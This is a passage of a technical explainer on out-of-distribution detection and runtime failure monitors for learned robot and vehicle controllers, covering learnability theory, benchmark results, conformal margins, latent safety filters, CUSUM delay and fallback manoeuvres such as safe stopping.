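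Exchangeability also fails easily. If all 999 calibration images come from one sunny trip, they resemble each other far more than they resemble images from tomorrow's trip. If they all come from summer, low winter sun could push 30% of harmless images above the threshold. This would not contradict the proof, because the 5% limit applies only to inputs from the conditions in which the company collected its calibration images.

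### What familiar data alone can teach a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any learning method could control false alarms and missed detections together. The training data come only from the familiar distribution. In service, an unknown share π of inputs comes from an unfamiliar one. The risk of a detector is its average loss:

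Risk = (1 − π)R_in + πR_out

In the simplest case, R_in is the false alarm rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the missed detection rate on unfamiliar ones. If the familiar inputs fall into several classes, R_in also includes the loss from confusing one class with another.

A "world" here is one combination of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and a value of π. Detection is learnable for a collection of worlds if, as the training set grows, a single algorithm's expected risk in each world approaches the lowest risk that any candidate detector could achieve there. A single rate of convergence must also hold for every world in the collection.

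For example, this can fail when the robot's camera produces only two images, one of dry-looking pavement and one of wet-looking pavement. On familiar trips, each appears half the time. Ice, the unfamiliar condition, always produces the wet-looking image. A detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of π, because it misses all the ice. A detector that alarms on the wet-looking image has a risk of (1 − π)/2, because it stops the robot on half of the familiar inputs. The first detector is better if π is below a third, and the second if π is above a third.

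The training data contain no ice, so they do not depend on π. Let q be the probability that training produces a detector that raises an alarm on the wet-looking image. If ice never occurs, the risk is at least q/2 higher than the best possible. If almost every input is ice, it is nearly 1 − q higher. The best compromise is q = 2/3, which still leaves a worst-case excess of one third, however many photographs of ice-free pavement are added to the training data.

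Fang and colleagues use overlaps of this kind to prove that no single method can learn from familiar data alone and approach the best achievable risk whatever the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are. The only exception is when all the candidate detectors raise alarms on exactly the same inputs. A practical detector may still work very well for a particular shift, and engineers often know something about the shifts they expect.

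Detection can remain unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions share no inputs, as Fang and colleagues prove in a second impossibility theorem. They assume that the candidates have finite VC dimension (a standard limit on how complicated their boundaries can be), that for every input at least one candidate would raise an alarm, and that there is no upper limit on how many inputs a candidate can accept. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a stronger version, with no limits on the candidates, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

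Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be entirely separate without any pattern distinguishing them. Suppose inputs are code numbers from one to a million, and a random half are familiar. After 1,000 training examples, the detector has no information about at least 499,000 of the familiar codes. If it rejects every code outside its training examples, nearly all familiar inputs cause false alarms, and if it accepts them, it misses the unfamiliar ones. Detectors avoid this problem by treating inputs close to familiar ones as familiar too.

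### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues show that when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions over a bounded set of inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution and any margin, however small, a single candidate must come within that margin of both the lowest possible R_in and the lowest possible R_out for every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it. The pavement example fails this condition because never raising an alarm gives the lowest R_in, raising one on the wet-looking image gives the lowest R_out, and no candidate can do both.

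If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap and the candidate detectors are fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images. But the number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 24,000 digits, so being learnable in this sense does not mean that a company could collect enough data.

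Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between uniform and non-uniform learnability. If detection is uniformly learnable, the company can calculate, before it knows anything about the town, a number of training images that is enough in every world in the collection. If detection is only non-uniformly learnable, the algorithm will still reach the target risk and stop, but the number of images it needs depends on the unknown distribution, so no limit set in advance covers every case.

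| What is true of every world in the collection | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The two distributions do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
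| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density, so no probability sits on the edge of the region | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The "no" entries mean that learning is impossible for the whole collection of such worlds. It may still be possible for a smaller one.

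A simple algorithm works when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, meaning that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and raises an alarm on the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its only errors are false alarms on familiar inputs that are more than τ from every training example.

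For example, suppose there is one feature, its familiar values lie within a known range of length 10, and τ is 1. Divide the range into ten intervals of length 1, and let pᵢ be the probability of interval i. Once an interval contains a training example, the detector accepts every value in it. The expected false alarm rate after n examples is therefore at most Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The same sum gave the failure rate left after the company had fixed every failure it observed. With ten intervals, the sum is at most 10/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. After 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.37%. The company can calculate this bound without knowing the pᵢ, so detection is uniformly learnable.

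If the range is unbounded, so is the number of intervals, and a heavy tail can make any fixed number of examples insufficient. Adding features causes a similar problem, since twenty features with ten intervals each give at least 10²⁰ cells, which makes the bound useless for any realistic amount of data. The company would also have to know τ, which is difficult when it does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

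The two papers also treat π differently. Garov and Chaudhuri fix it in advance, which makes the pavement example learnable because the algorithm can choose the better rule for that π. Learnability does not guarantee accuracy, however, since the best possible risk in that example is still a third when π is a third.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such a gap is plausible when an animal classifier is given a photograph of a car, but much less plausible for ice that looks like wet pavement.

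### Detectors for controllers

The theory above requires each input to be drawn independently, which is not the case in a control loop. A change in the dynamics also may not show in any single observation. Researchers mostly study detection under these conditions with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards.

In the *OOD-RL-Bench* demonstration, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. They introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each run, and compared each detector's score with its score at the same moment of a run without the fault. The table shows the best detector for seven of the faults. The last column gives the share of normal steps that trigger an alarm if the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps.

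| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor readings | Statistics over a short time window | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of familiar states | 0.997 | 1% |
| All movements larger than normal | Learned model of the dynamics | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine control that sticks | Density of familiar states | 0.919 | 51% |
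| Gradual change in the dynamics | Learned model of the dynamics | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed readings | Learned model of the dynamics | 0.697 | 85% |
| Changed response to one action | Learned model of the dynamics | 0.636 | 88% |

The two faults that are hardest to detect leave few traces in any single observation. A delayed reading is a real reading from up to ten steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself. In the last row, the lander responds abnormally only when it fires its main engine. The dynamics model also detected smaller faults less well. Its AUROC was 0.927 when the lander's movements were 120% larger than normal and 0.608 when they were 15% larger.

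Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration, since they come from one task and one policy, with 20 runs per fault. The sensor-fault tests also have a weakness, because the researchers changed the recorded readings after each run and the policy never acted on the faulty ones. A real robot with a noisy camera would steer differently, which could make the fault easier or harder to detect.

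Their later study, which introduced the comparison of 15 detectors, trained ten policies for each of six tasks. It also proposed a detector that learns two models, one predicting the next state from the current state and action, and the other working backwards. The detector measures how far the difference between the two models' likelihoods is from its normal value at that point in a run, then averages this over 20 steps. Its mean AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the best earlier dynamics-model detector. The advantage was largest for the weakest faults, where the scores were 0.923 and 0.827.

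That average covers only the four faults whose strength the researchers could vary reliably in all six tasks. Three alter recorded sensor readings, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. Results for the other faults were less consistent. With delayed readings, the new detector had an AUROC of only about 0.68 on two of the tasks. When the response to one kind of action changed, the new detector scored about 0.90 in a simple version of the video game Breakout, where the earlier dynamics model scored 0.60. On a simulated two-part pendulum, no detector exceeded 0.65 for the same kind of fault.

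Mittag and colleagues recommend using the forward model without the backward model, because that version detected faults slightly sooner and showed no significant difference in AUROC. Averaging over 20 steps improved the AUROC by about 0.04, while including the action in the models added only 0.01. They suggest this is because these policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information.

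The study also found that a common evaluation method can make detectors look better than they are. Many detectors' scores drift during a normal run, so when researchers compare scores from before and after a fault, the drift can look like detection. When Mittag and colleagues made that comparison on runs with no fault, eight of the 15 detectors, including their own, appeared to detect one. In the earlier moon-lander test, a detector that measured how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an average AUROC of 0.90 by the usual comparison, but 0.54 when each score was compared with one from the same moment in a normal run.

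Simple statistics can be enough to detect some shifts. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only the average of an episode's observations and a measure of their similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong alternatives on standard tests, with about 600 times less computation. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly show up in a few basic statistics. This agrees with the easy rows of the moon-lander table, but a fault that appears only during one action may barely change an average.

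The delivery robot would therefore need at least two detectors, one that compares camera images with the training images and one that compares the robot's movements with its commands. The first might detect an unfamiliar barrier, and the second might detect ice once the robot began to slide. But if each detector raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs, the two together could do so on up to 10%. To guarantee a total of at most 5%, the company would have to set stricter thresholds for raising an alarm, and each detector would then miss more of the shifts it was added to detect.

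## Monitors that predict failure instead of unfamiliarity

An OOD detector raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar, but the delivery robot's company wants an alarm when the robot is about to fail. The robot may steer safely around the first snowman it meets and yet clip a familiar kerb every week. Some monitors are therefore designed to predict failure directly. Unlike an OOD detector, most of them need something such as a definition of failure, a record of past failures or a model of what will happen next.

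### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. No such detector exists, but they knew which dataset each image came from, so they could simulate one by rejecting every unfamiliar image and accepting every familiar one.

They tested two types of image classifier on 27 unfamiliar datasets. Nine contained new classes of object, nine contained familiar objects in changed conditions (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and nine contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

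A classifier is always wrong about an image from a new class, because the right answer is not among its options. The perfect detector therefore caught every error on such images. Its median recall, the share of all errors that it caught, was still below 0.93, because it accepted familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Recall was even lower for changed conditions and attacks.

Recall could be much worse in service, because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. One of the networks misclassified 6.3% of familiar images. If half of all images showed new classes, a detector that flagged exactly those images would catch about 94% of that network's errors. If only 100 images in 10,000 showed new classes, it would catch those 100 errors and miss about 624 others, a recall of 14%.

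The detector also rejected many correct answers. When the researchers brightened the images, the same network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at one brightness level and to 55.2% at the next. A detector that rejects every image at the brighter of these two levels discards more correct answers than wrong ones.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The monitor that caught the largest share of the networks' errors did not have the highest recall for unfamiliar images, so a company that relied on an OOD benchmark could choose the wrong monitor. The researchers recommend testing monitors on the network's actual errors, with unfamiliar inputs included in the test. They also found that building one monitor only from training images that the network classified correctly raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision (the share of alarms that are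 correct).

These experiments date from 2022, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2023. They involved only classifiers of small images, so the figures do not carry over to a steering network. The argument still applies to any controller that makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Unlikely movements that stay safe

An unfamiliar input may not matter in a control loop, because the system can often recover from a poor action. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with cart-pole, a standard simulation in which a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They trained a small neural network on one version of the task, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted a run as safe if, for 20 steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees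 of vertical and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre.

For each setting, the researchers ran 100 simulations and calculated how likely the movements in them would have been in the original task. In many settings this likelihood dropped sharply, yet the pole stayed up. The controller performed well on average when the pole's mass changed, but tended to do worse as gravity increased and with a certain range of pole lengths. An OOD detector based on likelihood would have stopped many runs that were going well.

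### Predicting a violation

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that predicts where the system is going and checks whether that would break a safety rule. They tested it on a simulated model racing car that has to drive around a square of hallways without hitting the walls. A neural network steers the car using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

At each step, a second network takes the car's last five states (its position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five. The car must stay more than 0.3 m from every wall, and the monitor computes a robustness value that measures by how much the predicted path satisfies this rule. The value is the smallest predicted distance to a wall minus 0.3 m. If the predicted distances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 m, the value is 0.2 m. A negative value means the car is on course to break the rule. Engineers can write other rules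 in the same formal language, for example that the car must drive slowly until it has passed an obstacle.

The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted robustness is below a safety margin Cₜ. In the example, a margin of 0.15 m would give no alarm, but one of 0.25 m would.

To choose the margin, the monitor keeps a record of how much its earlier predictions overestimated the true robustness. An ordinary conformal method would set the margin so that it covers 90% of the errors in a fixed calibration set, but this works only while new errors resemble the old ones. Lin and colleagues instead use adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. It changes the margin during operation according to how often recent margins were too small:

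δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the share of steps on which the engineers will accept a margin that is too small, and eₜ is 1 if the latest margin was too small (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The margin covers a share 1 − δₜ of the recorded errors, so a lower δₜ gives a larger margin. The constant γ controls how fast δₜ changes. The researchers used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.0005. Nine steps without a miss therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to 10%.

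### What the adaptive margin guarantees

This rule needs no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, which is unusual. Adding up the updates over T steps shows why:

Average miss rate = δ + (δ₁ − δₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ)/(γT)

The formula subtracts the value after the last update from the starting value, δ₁. That final value cannot fall below −γ, because once δₜ is below zero, the margin covers every possible error and no further miss can occur. If δ₁ equals δ, the average miss rate is therefore at most δ + (δ + γ)/(γT).

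The car's runs lasted at most 200 steps. With T = 200, the bound is 0.1 + 0.105/(0.005 × 200) = 0.205, so the margin is guaranteed to be large enough on at least 79.5% of steps, compared with a target of 90%. Guaranteeing 89% would take 2,100 steps. A faster rate of γ = 0.05 would guarantee 88.5% after 200 steps, but a single miss would then cut δₜ from 0.1 to 0.055, so the margin could change sharply from step to step.

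The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so misses can cluster. At a miss rate of 20.5%, 41 of 200 steps are misses, and in the worst case the rule allows about 20 in a row before the margin grows large enough to stop them. Such clusters are plausible because predictions tend to fail in difficult places. In the researchers' tests, the share of steps on which the system was safe dropped suddenly at places such as sharp corners. Feedback also comes late, because the monitor cannot check whether a margin was large enough until the five predicted steps have passed, and by then the car may have hit the wall.

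Lin and colleagues also prove that if the monitor raises no alarm during a run, the car satisfies the rule at least as often as this bound, on average. For 200 steps, the bound is again 79.5%, far too low to support a safety case for a road vehicle.

Other conformal methods did worse at reaching their stated coverage. With a target of 90%, the fixed margin was large enough on only 72% of steps when the researchers added strong noise to the lidar. In a second test, coverage fell to 64% when a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track drove with up to five. A method designed for a limited distribution shift also failed. In the hallway test, it could tolerate a shift of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers estimated a shift of 0.14 even for runs under the original conditions.

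### Learning from the new condition

An adaptive margin makes up for bad predictions by raising more alarms. The researchers added incremental learning to improve the predictions themselves. The monitor saves stretches of driving where its prediction error was large, sorts them into groups and trains a new prediction network for each group. As the car drives, the monitor uses the network whose training data best match the car's recent movements. Keeping the old networks avoids the forgetting that can follow retraining.

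The table shows results for the hallway car with five of its 21 lidar beams missing. The last column gives the average warning time before a violation, out of a possible five steps.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Warning in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| Fixed conformal margin | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |

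Incremental learning increased the share of violations the monitor caught from about 56% to 94%, but it also increased false alarms from about 5 to 30 for every 100 violations. For most robots this would be a good tradeoff.

However, the monitor achieved this only after the researchers retrained its prediction network on runs with the five beams missing, giving 80% of the weight to runs that ended in a crash. The recall of 0.94 is therefore for a monitor that had already learned from crashes with the same fault. When a car loses five beams for the first time, its monitor has a recall of 0.56, and with that monitor the adaptive margin caught no more violations than the fixed one.

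The adaptive margin helped more when the lidar readings were noisy. It raised recall from 0.90 to 0.96 without retraining, although precision fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Incremental learning then brought precision back to 0.79 and raised recall to 0.98.

All these results assume that the monitor knows the car's state, the map and the positions of obstacles without error, so the missing beams affect only the network that steers. Lin and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, to separate predicting violations from measuring the state. A real car would probably use the same lidar to work out its own position, so the fault could cause errors in the monitor as well.

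### Learning to recognise dangerous images

A monitor that works directly from camera images does not need an exact state during operation. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built one for a simulated light aircraft that taxis along a runway. The aircraft's controller uses a neural network to estimate, from wing camera images, how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The system fails if the aircraft leaves the runway.

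The researchers used a flight simulator to find the positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds. They did this for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover. They then took 20,000 images in each combination and labelled an image as dangerous if it was taken from one of those positions and headings. A second network learned to predict these labels from the image alone.

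This labelling records what happens to the whole aircraft, which can differ from how well the first network did. In some places the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a poor estimate from the network, while in others a small error led to a failure a few seconds later. The researchers also trained five versions of the steering network and used disagreement between them as a warning. This missed some dangerous places, where all five agreed on a wrong estimate, and flagged some safe ones, where they disagreed.

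At a new time of day and at two new airports, the monitor caught between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images. It learned that an image taken near the edge of the runway is often dangerous by day but can be safe at night, when the runway lights help the steering network. It also learned that the steering network confuses some runway markings with the centreline.

One of the test runways had yellow lines, which caused failures in the steering network that the monitor often missed. The monitor had learned from thousands of failures, but no runway in its training data had yellow lines. It also made many errors close to the boundary between safe and dangerous positions, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes.

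On one runway, the monitor caught about 92% of dangerous images, but slowing the aircraft after each alarm reduced the share of starting positions and headings that led to failure only from 25.8% to 18.2%. Running the monitor and fallback also reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 commands per second, which was still fast enough for taxiing. All the tests took place in the simulator.

### Failure detectors for robot arms

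Failure is harder to define with a formula for a robot arm that folds towels. The towel can slip, bunch up or end up folded the wrong way, and the company would need examples of each to train a classifier. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that avoids the need for these examples by learning only from successful runs.

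FAIL-Detect scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that changes over the course of the task. Of the several scores the researchers tried, the best uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise clustered around zero. A new observation that ends up far from zero gets a high score. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that, for example, at most 10% of successful runs cause a false alarm at any point, provided the new runs resemble the calibration runs.

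This is still a form of OOD detection, but it compares the robot's progress with successful progress instead of only checking whether the scene is familiar. In the tests, scores often jumped at the moment something visibly went wrong, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks, including one in which two arms pass a hammer between them. They also tested it on real arms folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unseen conditions in simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm during a run. With the real arms, they started with a crumpled towel next to a spatula, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones.

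The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. Random guessing gives 50%. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% with the real arms. A company could not know which score would be best in each setting before seeing the results, so a single score used throughout would do somewhat worse.

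Even a detector that caught 76% of failures and left 76% of good trips alone would cause many needless stops where failures are rare. In the invented winter figures, the delivery robot's controller alone fails on 200 trips in 10,000. The detector would catch 152 of these failures but also interrupt 2,352 of the 9,800 good trips, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

Thresholds set from familiar runs worked well enough after the simulated camera moved. With the real arms, they sometimes led the detector to mark almost every run in an unseen condition as a failure, partly because successful runs there were often slow or jerky. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new condition helped, but the company has to notice the condition and collect those runs first. The real-arm results are less certain because they come from about 50 runs per setting, rather than the roughly 2,000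 in simulation.

FAIL-Detect was much faster than STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 action sequences from the policy and checks whether they are consistent over time. FAIL-Detect's best score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC. In nearly all the simulated settings, STAC raised the alarm only after a successful run would already have finished.

### Detectors that work across tasks

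FAIL-Detect needs separate training for each task. This is a problem for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, because people can give them tasks that their makers never tested. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but on only 30–60% at new ones.

The paper presents a detector that uses the model's internal features, the numbers the model computes just before it chooses an action. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks, turns these features into a failure score. In one simulated benchmark, features from failing runs of different tasks were close together, which suggests that some signs of failure do not depend on the task.

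The researchers tested the detector in simulation and on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. For each task they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs. They trained the detector on ten tasks and held out the other three as unseen tasks. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
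|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on failures and successes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Distance to stored failures and successes | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score, adapted | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

On unseen tasks with the real arm, the new detector was only slightly better than guessing, and FAIL-Detect's score was close to guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FAIL-Detect, because the researchers had to adapt its score to this kind of model and to data from failed runs. They suggest the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. If so, training on past failures helps with new tasks mainly when those tasks fail in similar ways.

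The researchers used successful runs of seen tasks to set thresholds meant to limit false alarms, then applied those thresholds to unseen tasks. The false alarm rate was close to the chosen limit in two of the five test settings but exceeded it in the other three, probably because the unseen tasks differed from those used for calibration.

The detector adds less than a millisecond per step and often raises an alarm before a human observer would step in. In one simulated setting, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The features probably already show by then that the task or starting position is hard, since an alarm that early cannot be a response to a mistake the robot has made.

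### Asking a vision-language model

Another option is to show camera images to a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, and ask whether the robot is succeeding. The model might recognise a roadworks barrier or a spilled drink that never appeared in the robot's training data. It could also judge success from a description of the task, without examples of failure.

The main obstacle is delay. *SAFE* describes the delay from querying a large vision-language model as significant for a robot that must act in real time. STAC's designers combined it with a vision-language model, but Xu and colleagues left that part out of their comparison to keep the method as fast as possible. Neither paper reports how accurate monitors that use vision-language models are, so their tests do not show whether the extra knowledge would justify the delay.

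How much delay matters depends on the failure. If a monitor took two seconds to produce an answer, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel three metres in that time. The answer would come too late to prevent a collision, but the monitor could still detect that the robot has been waiting behind a parked van or is delivering to the wrong door.

### Latent safety filters

All these monitors raise an alarm, and another component has to respond. A latent safety filter predicts failure and also learns how to avoid it. Like the filters described earlier, it checks each proposed action, but it learns from camera images both the model of the world and the boundary of what is safe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the method for hazards that are hard to describe with equations, such as a robot arm spilling the contents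 of a bag.

The filter relies on a world model. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state z′ after each possible action a. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. The filter then learns a value for each state:

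V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

The value is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest available action. If the best plan leads through margins of 3, 1 and 2, the value is 1. If even the best plan includes a margin of −1, the value is negative and the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter lets the policy act as long as the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise replaces the policy's action with the safest one.

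The calculation takes place inside the world model, so it can go wrong wherever that model does. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a purple rectangle. The training data contain no runs in which the car enters the rectangle. The world model predicts that if the car did enter, it would suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

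To fix this, they train several prediction networks and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The filter then steers away from situations that the world model cannot predict, as well as from known hazards. Randomness that all the networks agree on does not count as disagreement. For example, if they all predict that a loose paving stone may tip either way, the prediction is still reliable even though the outcome is uncertain.

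Seo and colleagues report that the filter prevented failures in simulation and with a real robot arm, including in the block-stacking game Jenga, where the training data lacks most of the ways the tower can fall. They use conformal prediction to set the limit on disagreement, so the guarantee again covers false alarms but not missed hazards.

The encoder can cause a failure that no later component can correct. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a world model usually learns to predict its own next latent state, and can do this well while discarding information needed for control. If the encoder does not encode the level of liquid in a cup, images of a full cup and a half-empty one that are otherwise identical produce the same latent state and the same value, so the filter treats them alike.

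Researchers have tried adding safety labels to the world model's training, or training a separate encoder on those labels alone. Both approaches train the encoder to keep the relevant information, but only for hazards that somebody has labelled. The original filter's definition of failure is also fixed during training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the definition change while the robot operates, so a user could tell the robot to avoid something new. The user still has to know what to avoid, and the latent state has to represent it.

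## From alarm to safe action

An alarm helps only if it leads to safer behaviour. When the delivery robot's detector reports an unfamiliar barrier, the robot has to change what it is doing before it reaches the barrier, and the new behaviour has to be safe at that spot. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that most studies of monitors for learned perception cover only the detection of unsafe predictions, although a monitor also has to start a recovery.

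### A chain of three probabilities

Suppose the controller is about to fail. The probability that the monitor and its fallback prevent the failure is:

P(detected) × P(in time, if detected) × P(fallback safe, if detected in time)

If the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.77. With this monitor as the only patch, coverage is therefore 77%, and 23% of the original failures remain. A perfect detector would raise coverage only to 81%. To reach 99% with three equally reliable steps, each would have to work 99.7% of the time.

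Each probability depends on the steps before it, so a company cannot measure them separately under convenient conditions. Suppose the delivery robot stops safely in every one of 1,000 tests on an empty pavement. In service, half of its timely alarms might occur on road crossings, where a stop is safe only 60% of the time. The last probability would then be 0.8, and coverage would drop to 68%.

### How long detection takes

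The conformal detector described earlier judged each image separately, so at ten images a second its 5% false alarm rate would mean a needless stop every two seconds on average. A usable monitor has to combine evidence from many readings, which takes time.

The standard method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let p₀ be the distribution of a reading in normal conditions and p₁ its distribution after a change. CUSUM gives each reading x the score ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), which is positive if the reading is more likely after the change. It adds up the scores, but never lets the total fall below zero:

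Wₜ = max{0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ))}

The monitor raises an alarm when the total Wₜ reaches a threshold h. In normal conditions the average score is negative, so Wₜ stays near zero. After the change, the average score is D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one reading gives that the change has happened. Wₜ therefore takes about h/D readings to reach h.

The average number of readings between false alarms is at least eʰ. If the company wants this average to be γ, it can set h = ln γ, which gives:

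Average delay ≈ ln γ / D readings

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no method with the same average time between false alarms can have a noticeably shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change than the CUSUM test, which raises an alarm when accumulated evidence of a change passes a threshold.

Suppose the robot takes ten readings a second and the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 hours. That is one false alarm per 360 million readings, so ln γ is 19.7. The table shows the delay for normally distributed readings whose average shifts.

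| Shift, in standard deviations | D | Average delay | Distance travelled at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.05 | 39 seconds | 59 m |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 3.9 seconds | 5.9 m |
| 1.41 | 1 | 2 seconds | 3 m |

A delay of 39 seconds may be acceptable for a slowly wearing motor, but not for a robot about to drive onto a road. Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms, or one every ten hours, only cuts the delay for the smallest shift from 39 to 26 seconds. A better sensor helps more, because doubling D halves the delay.

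The formula assumes that readings are independent, but camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. In an extreme case, the image changes only once a second, so nine out of ten readings add no information. With D = 0.05 for each new image, the delay would be almost six minutes. If the company ignored the repetition, CUSUM would count each image ten times, and false alarms could come every few minutes instead of every 10,000 hours.

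CUSUM also requires p₁, which nobody knows for a situation that nobody foresaw. Suppose the company tunes the method for a shift of 1.41 standard deviations, but the real shift is less than half that. The average score then stays negative, and the monitor will raise an alarm only by chance. Some versions test for many possible shifts at once, but they need a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. No version can detect a change that doesn't affect the readings. On ice that looks like wet pavement, D is zero until the robot brakes and starts to slide.

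### What a fallback has to know

A fallback takes over when information about the surroundings is least reliable, but every kind of fallback needs some of that information.

| Fallback | What it must know about the new situation |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether the brakes will grip, and whether this is a safe place to stand still for as long as necessary |
| A backup controller | The robot's state, from sensors that still work, and how the robot now responds to commands |
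| A plan that keeps a recovery route open | Where the safe places are and whether the robot can still reach one, before any alarm |
| A remote operator | What is happening around the robot, through a working connection and early enough to act |

Even stopping, which seems the least demanding of these actions, can leave a vehicle at risk. Regulations for automated vehicles call the act of stopping safely a minimal risk manoeuvre and the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, which may not be safe. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including sudden ice, roadworks with special signals, a lost radio connection and combinations of events that the designers never imagined. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver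 Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects publicly reported incidents in which stopping caused trouble. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in the same city reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered it out of the way. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

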